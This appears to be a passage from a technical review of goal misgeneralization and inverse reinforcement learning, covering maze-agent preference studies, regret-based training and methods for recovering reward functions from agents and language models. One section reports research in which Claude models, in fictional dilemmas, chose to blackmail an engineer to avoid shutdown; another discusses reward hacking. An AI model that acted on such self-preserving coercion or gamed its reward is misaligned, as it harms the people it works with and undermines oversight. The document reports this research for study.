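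The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. For their modelling, they added agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

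In the tests, each maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The agents had never earned a reward for choosing between two goals, so they might have chosen erratically.

To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. The probability that an agent prefers object A to object B is then

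1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V is an object's score for that agent. For example, a lead of 200 points means a preference of about 76%. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Averaged over the full set of agents, 89.7% of these predictions were right, leaving out pairs that were nearly tied. So 24 scores summarise an agent's choices among 276 pairs fairly well, including choices it had not yet made when the researchers fitted the scores.

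Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the ranking varied with the object used in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Early goals also survived later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still sought out blue things and diamonds, though the second stage rewarded neither. When two goals shared a feature, training on the first could also limit what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Swapping the order of two such goals could change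 the agent's final preferences considerably.

These results disagree with the 89% preference for colour that Langosco and colleagues found. The two groups used different pictures and different networks, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image for the earlier agent made the lines invisible about half the time. The invisible lines can't be the whole explanation, because agents still tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line after Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the problem. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that networks prefer shape or that they prefer colour.

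### Simulating how goals form

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 for everything else.
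2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, w. The value it assigns to an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of constants. S controls how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature spills over to another.
3. Turn values into choices with softmax. If the maze holds only the goal, the probability of reaching it is e^v / (1 + e^v), where the 1 stands for reaching nothing.
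4. Simulate a stage of training with 100 small changes to w, each of which follows the policy gradient for that stage's goal. An added term, weighted by a constant τ, favours some randomness and stops the goal's value from growing once it reaches 1/τ.
5. If there is a second stage, start it with the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, then adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to bring the two closer.

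The last step fits 57 constants, which are the same for all 298 agents. After that, simulated agents differ only in their training history.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, a stage that runs to completion has a simple result:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the goal's value before the stage began, and |Sᵀφ|² is the sum of the squared entries of Sᵀφ. Many settings of w would give the goal a value of 1/τ, and training moves w to the nearest one. In the special case of the mouse with two cues, suppose S multiplies the smell by 1 and the lamp by 2, and 1/τ is 5. Then Sᵀφ is (1, 2), |Sᵀφ|² is 5, and a w that starts at zero ends at (1, 2). The smell again has a value of 1 and the lamp a value of 4.

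The formula also explains how one stage of training can hold back the next. The table shows its results for the constants that Brown and Young fitted, with w starting at zero for simplicity. Each number is a feature's value as a fraction of 1/τ, the value that the latest goal ends up with.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
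| red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42. The second stage only has to add the remaining 0.58, and part of that increase goes to red. Crosses therefore end with a value of 0.25, compared with 0.67 for an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call this effect "blocking" when it occurs in animals. A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

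### How well the simulation predicts

The method predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out episodes where the agent reached neither object, so some of the success came from predicting when agents would reach nothing.

They also measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The simulation scored 0.151, and random guessing scored 0.368. Fitting the value of every feature separately to each agent's actual choices lowered the score only to 0.125, which is the best that any method can do by adding up feature values. The simulation therefore achieves most of the improvement over random guessing that such a method can achieve.

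A variant of the method that used only the last stage of training picked the right object in 77.3% of pairs. Another variant, which used both goals but not their order, picked correctly in 87.1%, almost as good as the full method. On average, then, order added little, though it can matter a lot for particular pairs of goals.

A stricter check was to fit the constants only to agents with one stage of training and then predict those with two. The gap was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing, which is good evidence that the method has captured something about how the agents learn.

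These results come from one kind of network and one training algorithm in a small maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work suggests that some preferences would change on retraining. The researchers also knew in advance which features mattered, because they had built every object from a colour and a shape. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, and its goals may not be sums of separate features.

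### More varied training

One remedy is to train in situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing its stand-in require different behavior. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

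Adding a few training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one doesn't always stop agents from pursuing the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of such levels. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third.

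Their first theorem explains how this can happen. Let α be the share of levels that separate the goals, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the stand-in can lose at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never reaches the exact maximum, and if it stops within α of the maximum, it may produce this agent.

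Training can also be slow to correct the two-cue mouse's preference. Suppose the mouse already prefers the lamp, and that in 1% of episodes the food comes with the smell while the lamp is elsewhere. The mouse chooses the smell in only 5% of those episodes. REINFORCE without a baseline makes no update when the reward is 0, so the mouse gets a correcting update about once in 2,000 episodes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets. In the nine-square world, the network that always heads for the top right has no regret when the cheese is there. Its regret is almost 0.9 when the cheese is at the bottom right, so a program that selects for high regret would choose that level repeatedly. The second theorem shows that if the agent can see everything relevant about the level, and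 training brings its worst-case regret to within ε of the minimum, then its return will be within ε of the best on any mixture of levels it meets later.

In practice, the program keeps a store of levels on which the agent seems to do badly and trains on those. Some versions also make small random edits to the stored levels. In the cheese maze, every version tested produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the generated levels separated the goals.

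Calculating regret requires the best possible return on a level, which is usually unknown. One estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level instead. This failed in the keys-and-chests world, where agents seldom did well by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low. The method that combined this estimate with random edits did worse than ordinary training. With the exact best return, the same method worked in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

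The method also needs separating levels, or a way to create them, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Developers can arrange this in a maze, but it is harder when the relevant difference involves something that never changed during training and nobody thought to vary.

### Teaching a language model the reasons

Developers who train a language model to behave well face this problem because they can't train it on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the problem by giving Anthropic's Claude models fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut them down. In three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

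The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did the right thing, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same improvement from much less data by training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations matched 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19%.

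This may be because refusing to blackmail someone in a story is consistent with many rules, including narrow ones about stories of that type, and an explanation rules out some of them. Kutasov and colleagues also think the original model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, where fictional AIs often behave badly. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Early goals persisted in a similar way in the maze agents, although the evidence here is less direct.

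They therefore tried changing what the model learns from text. Training it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks designed to make the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, reports that the effects of training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chatbots and agents.

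Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods. They say that these methods are only part of the solution and that their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. They also found that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This was true even of Claude Opus 4.5, which never chose the harmful option in their tests.

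## Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour might settle what it pursues if its training does not. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high return under a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that given behaviour would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought solving it could help machines acquire skills from experts and help scientists work out what reward a natural system optimises.

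### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the simplest version, the observer knows how the environment works, knows the agent's whole policy and assumes the policy is optimal. A reward function fits if no other policy would earn a higher return under it.

Take three places in a row, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move one place along, and the episode ends when it enters C. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent always moves on. Let m be the reward for moving from B to C, and w the reward for waiting at B. Moving at once earns m, while waiting one step and then moving earns w + 0.9m. Moving is therefore the best choice whenever

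w ≤ 0.1m

A reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for everything else satisfies this, as does a reward of 100 for entering C and 9 for each step of waiting. Rewards of 0 throughout also satisfy it, because every option then earns the same. The inequality at A is similar. Ng and Russell showed that in any finite world, the reward functions that fit are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities like these.

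One way to choose among the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour is to favour those that are mostly zero and that make the agent's actions much better than the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is the right one.

The ambiguity is the main difficulty for someone who wants to know the agent's goal, but it does little harm if the aim is to copy a skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even though it may not recover that function.

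### Changing the rewards without changing the behaviour

There is a general recipe for producing rewards that fit equally well. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where s' is the state that the step leads to. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the new return is

Σ γᵗ [r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ γᵗ r_t − Φ(s₀)

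The potentials cancel because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it, leaving only the potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀). If an episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last potential to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The agent's actions cannot affect Φ(s₀), so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. Ng and two colleagues published this result in 1999 as a way to give a learning agent hints without changing what it should learn.

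Suppose that in the chain, entering C earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 5 and 0. The rewards change as follows:

| Step | Old reward | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| stay at B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent acts exactly as before under the new rewards, although anyone who read them at face value would think that it loves B and hates C. At B, the return is now −4 for leaving at once, −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1 for waiting one step and then leaving, and −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5 for waiting forever. Under the old rewards, the same three plans had returns of 1, 0.9 and 0. Each return has fallen by 5, so leaving at once is still best.

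The difference matters once the environment changes. Suppose a passage opens directly from A to C. An agent that earns 1 for entering C takes it, because arriving a step sooner is worth 1 instead of 0.9. An observer who had inferred a reward of 4.5 for entering B and −4 for entering C would predict that the agent avoids the passage, even though both reward functions fit everything the agent did in the original chain.

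### Learning from an agent's mistakes

Few agents take the best action every time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this by assuming that the probability of a behaviour rises exponentially with its return. When the outcome of each action is certain, one extra unit of return makes a route e (about 2.7) times as likely. If an agent takes one of two routes 73% of the time, an observer can infer that the return of that route is higher by 1. If the agent always took the better route, the observer could infer which route had the higher return, but not how much higher it was.

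When chance affects what happens next, researchers usually apply the same idea one step at a time:

π(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ e^Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × the average of V(s')

V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s,b)

The sums run over every action b available to the agent. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a and then choosing later actions in the same noisy way, plus a bonus for keeping those later choices random. Entropy measures this randomness, and the method is named after the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond the evidence.

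Economists reached the same equations from a different starting point. They assumed that people always choose what they like best, but that their preferences include passing whims an economist cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these whims follow a particular bell-like distribution, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions could show whether an agent chooses at random or has hidden whims.

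### How much one environment can reveal

For a maximum-entropy agent in one known environment, with a known discount factor, potentials are essentially the only source of ambiguity about its reward function. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this in economics in 2002, and Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved a version for reinforcement learning in 2021.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy. Then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂, so Q₁ − Q₂ equals V₁ − V₂, which depends only on the state. Call this difference D(s). The second equation then gives

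r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = D(s) − γ × the average of D(s')

This is the same kind of change as before, with −D as the potential.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. In the nine-square world with the cheese fixed at the top right, the mouse can start a step from eight squares and has three actions in each, so there are 24 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each square add up to 1, so only two per square are independent, or 16 in total. The remaining eight unknowns are the potentials of the eight squares.

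Economists often resolve this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the cost of a new engine was part of the model. Assuming that waiting at B is worth 0 rules out the chain's potential of 5, which would make waiting worth −0.5. But nobody can look up what waiting is worth to a neural network, so the inferred reward function depends on the assumption.

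A good fit is also weak evidence that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, log π(a|s) is itself a reward function that explains the policy perfectly. At the start square, the hand-built mouse network gives up, right and down probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A maximum-entropy agent that received rewards of −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35 for those moves, and the corresponding log-probabilities everywhere else, would behave exactly like the network. These rewards are just the logarithms of the policy's probabilities and are not defined in terms of cheese.

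The same paper shows that the ambiguity can be ignored as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed, because every reward function in the family then gives the same difference in value between any two policies. But if γ fell to 0.5 in the chain, an agent with the new rewards would rather wait at B forever, for a reward of −1, than leave for a reward of −4. An agent with the old rewards would still leave.

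### Observing the agent in several environments

Observing an agent in different environments can show that a proposed reward function is wrong, as the new passage in the chain does. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how far such observations can narrow down the reward function. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and are the same in every environment, and that the agent acts optimally in each one.

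Some ambiguity remains even then, because adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes which behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh treat these changes as a choice of units, like dollars or cents, and set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The observer also has to assume that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

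An experimenter who can build any environment can find the rest with very few experiments:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choices rule out half the candidates for the best state at a time. A similar search finds the worst state.
2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.
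3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 70% chance of leading to the best state, the state's reward is 0.7.

One environment can test all the states at once, and each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty. For 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred value averaged more than 5, even with the best of the methods they tried. With 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27. The better of two ways of choosing mazes at random reduced it only to 0.97.

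A neural network is in some ways ideal for such experiments, because researchers can copy it, put it in any maze they can build, and read off its exact action probabilities. But each new maze also takes the network further from its training conditions, which makes it less likely to act optimally for any simple reward. For example, the sphere-following agent trained by Shah and colleagues got stuck near the edge of the map when they turned its view upside down. An observer who assumed that the agent was acting optimally would have to infer a reward function that favoured being there.

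### If the agent may be irrational

Inferring a reward function is much harder without assuming that the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

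Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is free to vary. A mouse that runs to the cheese may like cheese and plan well. It may equally hate cheese and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would suit it. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe some explanations that are plainly useless:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
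- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does in each state, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

Observing the agent in new environments cannot identify the reward function, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not help either, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

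If a planner and a reward fit the policy, a program that specifies both can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the useless explanations adds only a few lines to that program, so it is almost as short as possible. Turning the cheese-lover into the cheese-hater also takes only a few lines, which reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back.

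Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. It would have to describe a person's biases, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The whole argument also depends on using a programming language in which the extra lines are short.

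The cheese-lover and the cheese-hater act identically, so someone who only wants to predict the present policy doesn't need to tell them apart. The difference matters if the planner changes. If more training made both mice better at getting what they want, the cheese-lover would reach the cheese sooner and the cheese-hater would start to avoid it.

People often agree about what someone wants and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour alone. An algorithm would need similar assumptions.

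### Which assumptions fit a trained network

Researchers can know how a network's behaviour came about, unlike a person's. Training repeatedly made actions more likely when they led to higher returns. This is a good reason to reject the self-defeating planner as an explanation, at least in situations like those in training. But it does not show which of the things that accompanied reward the network pursues, and it is weak evidence of how well the network will plan elsewhere.

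Whether a network is a maximum-entropy agent depends on its training. A softmax output is not enough to show that it is one, because the scores fed into the softmax need not be expected returns. Some training programs add a bonus for randomness to the reward. A policy that exactly optimized this combined objective would satisfy the maximum-entropy equations for the training reward, with rewards measured in units set by the size of the bonus. Real training stops short of that optimum, and there is no reason to expect an agent trained without the bonus to make mistakes in the proportions the equations require.

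Researchers can also test the assumption of noisy rationality directly. The Elo formula that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents is the maximum-entropy rule for a choice between two options, with a 400-point difference corresponding to odds of ten to one. Its accuracy on new pairs of objects supports the assumption for choices between coloured shapes in a small maze, but doesn't show whether the agents took sensible routes. The observer also needs to know what the agent believes about its surroundings, and mistakes about those beliefs are a separate source of error.

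### Recovering a language model's reward

Language models trained on human preferences come closer than most networks to meeting the maximum-entropy assumption. Developers start with a base model and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would. They then tune the base model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. If β is the size of the penalty, the best possible tuned model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

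π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R(x,y) = β log [π_tuned(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The first answer's reward must then exceed the second's by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can infer the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt from behaviour, but not between answers to different prompts.

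*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this formula with a method that needs only samples of text from the two models. For each prompt, the method mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the base model. It then trains a new network to pick out the tuned model's answer from each mix. The network's score for an answer is the recovered reward.

Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B with five different reward models and found that the recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers to those of the original tuned model 46% to 49% of the time, so the new models were nearly as good. A standard method that imitates the tuned model without recovering a separate reward did slightly better, so success at copying behaviour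 doesn't show that a recovered reward is correct.

The recovered reward is easier to examine than the tuned model. Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the reward network's activations. This second network represents activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. They then looked for features that added unusually large amounts to the reward on examples of reward hacking. For a model that had learned to give long answers, they found 22 such features, for things like repetition, padding and needless caveats. The search needs around 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacking, so it is less useful for a problem nobody has thought of.

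These features belong to the new reward network, which learns only how the tuned model's answers differ from the base model's. Any preference that the base model already had and that tuning did not change cancels out of the ratio, so it does not appear in the recovered reward. Beigi and colleagues say they do not need to recover the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour.

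Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, also compared answers from before and after tuning. They used small models (135 million to 410 million parameters) that they had tuned to write less toxic text. Their method assumes that the tuned model's answer should always receive a higher reward than the base model's. It puts extra emphasis on "failures", the pairs that the recovered reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and requires a clearer difference between the two answers' scores.

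The results for one of the models were scored in two ways. The first, AUC, is the chance that the recovered reward ranks a good example above a bad one. The second is the distance between the recovered reward and the true one after removing differences in scale and average. This distance ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 2 for exact opposites.

| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
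| standard maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels sorted examples best, but its reward was the furthest from the true one. The paper's text describes this distance as the smallest, but its results table shows it was the largest. Patel and colleagues prove that their extra constraints leave fewer reward functions that fit, but this helps only if the true one remains. When a tuned model writes something as toxic as the base model did, the true reward gives the two outputs about the same score, so a method that requires a clear difference between them will reject the true reward.

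The failure-aware rewards were still useful for training. Models trained on them produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, which starts with more information, namely the actual reward scores and a series of checkpoints from training. A language model reads how the answers changed and proposes objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Another model scores answers on each proposed objective. The program keeps the objective that best accounts for the part of the reward still unexplained, provided that several judges score it consistently and that it follows a steady trend over training. It then repeats the process.

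To test a list of objectives, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the list and measured how much of the original reward it earned. The new models earned more than 90% of what models trained on the original reward did. In a separate test, people saw an original model's answer and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the closest competitor, so the resemblance was modest.

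The method was more impressive at finding side effects. Chen and colleagues applied it to training with a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 trials, it found an objective that a language-model judge considered misaligned, such as becoming more permissive about illegal acts. Two versions of a simpler method, which asks a language model for all the objectives at once, found such an objective in 0% and 5.9% of trials.

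Obj-Disco fits its objectives to the reward scores, so it mainly explains what the reward signal encourages. The checkpoints help it find objectives that training moved the model toward, but the model could still have learned a proxy for them. IR³ and the failure-aware method fit the model's behaviour, so they could in principle detect a proxy if the prompts included cases where the proxy and the original objective led to different answers.

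Both groups measured success partly by closeness to the training reward, so a method that correctly found that a model was pursuing something else would get a worse score. Testing whether a method can detect this requires models whose real aims researchers already know, which is one reason they plant objectives in models.

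## Predicting an agent in new situations and measuring how goal-directed it is

An observer who cannot identify an agent's reward function may still be able to predict what the agent will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are entitled to treat a system as though it had beliefs and goals because doing so helps us predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. He called treating a system this way the intentional stance. It is most useful for things that are too complicated to predict from their physics or their design.

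*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess how bears might act as the climate changes, without studying their brains.

### Knowing the goal but not the choice

Such predictions can fail even when the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues imagine an observer who knows what the agent maximises and has seen how each possible decision turns out in the training environment. The agent picks the decision that scores highest under its model of how the world works. It is also "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in training.

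In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients healthy as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Their blood pressure has two levels, also 0 and 1, and may affect how well each treatment works. After training, the AI treats patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments make each type healthy under each of two models the AI might have learned.

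| Type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training (both models) | Works with second drug, model A | Works with second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only 1 | only 1 | only 1 |
| 2 | 0 | only 1 | neither | only 0 |
| 3 | 0 | only 0 | only 1 | only 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | only 1 | only 0 |

An AI with model A and an AI with model B behave identically in training, and both are right about everything that happens there. With the second drug, model A predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Model B predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The two AIs will therefore prescribe different treatments, though nobody could have told them apart from any record of their training. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 anyway. They disagree about the other 60% of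 patients because neither AI saw in training what happens to those patients at level 1.

An observer can sometimes rule an action out all the same. Let P_d(z, healthy) be the share of training patients who have blood pressure z and are healthy under treatment d, and let P_d(z) be the share who have blood pressure z. If the AI observes nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment d* when some other treatment d satisfies

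P_d(z, healthy) − [P_d*(z, healthy) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

The first term assumes that treatment d fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. The bracket assumes that d* works for all of them. If d still scores higher, no model that fits the training data could make the AI prefer d*.

For treatment 0, the sum is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. For treatment 1, it is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues proved that the condition is exact, so no other analysis of the same data could rule one out. But if more than two thirds of the training patients had had level 1, with the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

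The bounds get worse when the observer can assume less:

| What the observer can assume | Bound for treatment 0 | Bound for treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is exactly right about training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points about any event in training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a stand-in for health, which is present in at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
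| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that the training behaviour provides no information. The third row is the most relevant to trained networks, which may have learned a stand-in for their reward. If the observer can't assume any link between the stand-in and health, the bound in that row also falls to −1. Evidence that the AI is also right about other environments improves the bounds by narrowing the range of models it could have.

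Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are fair in this sense.

### Recovering an agent's model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer who can give an agent many different goals can learn about its environment from its policy. If the agent is good at reaching all of those goals, the observer can work out the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next.

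Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one square and then landing on another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and the agent must observe the state fully.

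The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a mouse lives on a slippery floor, where an attempt to move up succeeds 70% of the time. The observer gives it a goal that involves ten attempts to move up. If the mouse steps left first, it wins if at most r attempts succeed. If it steps right first, it wins if more than r succeed. Stepping right is better when r is 6, with a 65% chance of winning, and stepping left is better when r is 7, with a 62% chance. An ideal mouse therefore switches from right to left when r reaches 7, and the observer can infer that moving up works about seven times in ten.

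More attempts give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the slippery floor and an agent with a failure rate of 0, the error is at most 0.065 at a goal depth of 101. Making the goals about a hundred times deeper, to 10,001, cuts this bound to 0.0065. The estimate can be accurate even for an agent with a failure rate of 90%, if the agent keeps to that rate on deep enough goals.

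The exception is an agent that cares only about the next step. It only has to pick the action most likely to produce the result it wants immediately, so it would make the same choice whether two actions worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that one cannot bound any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses correctly.

Real agents do well at some goals and very badly at others. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

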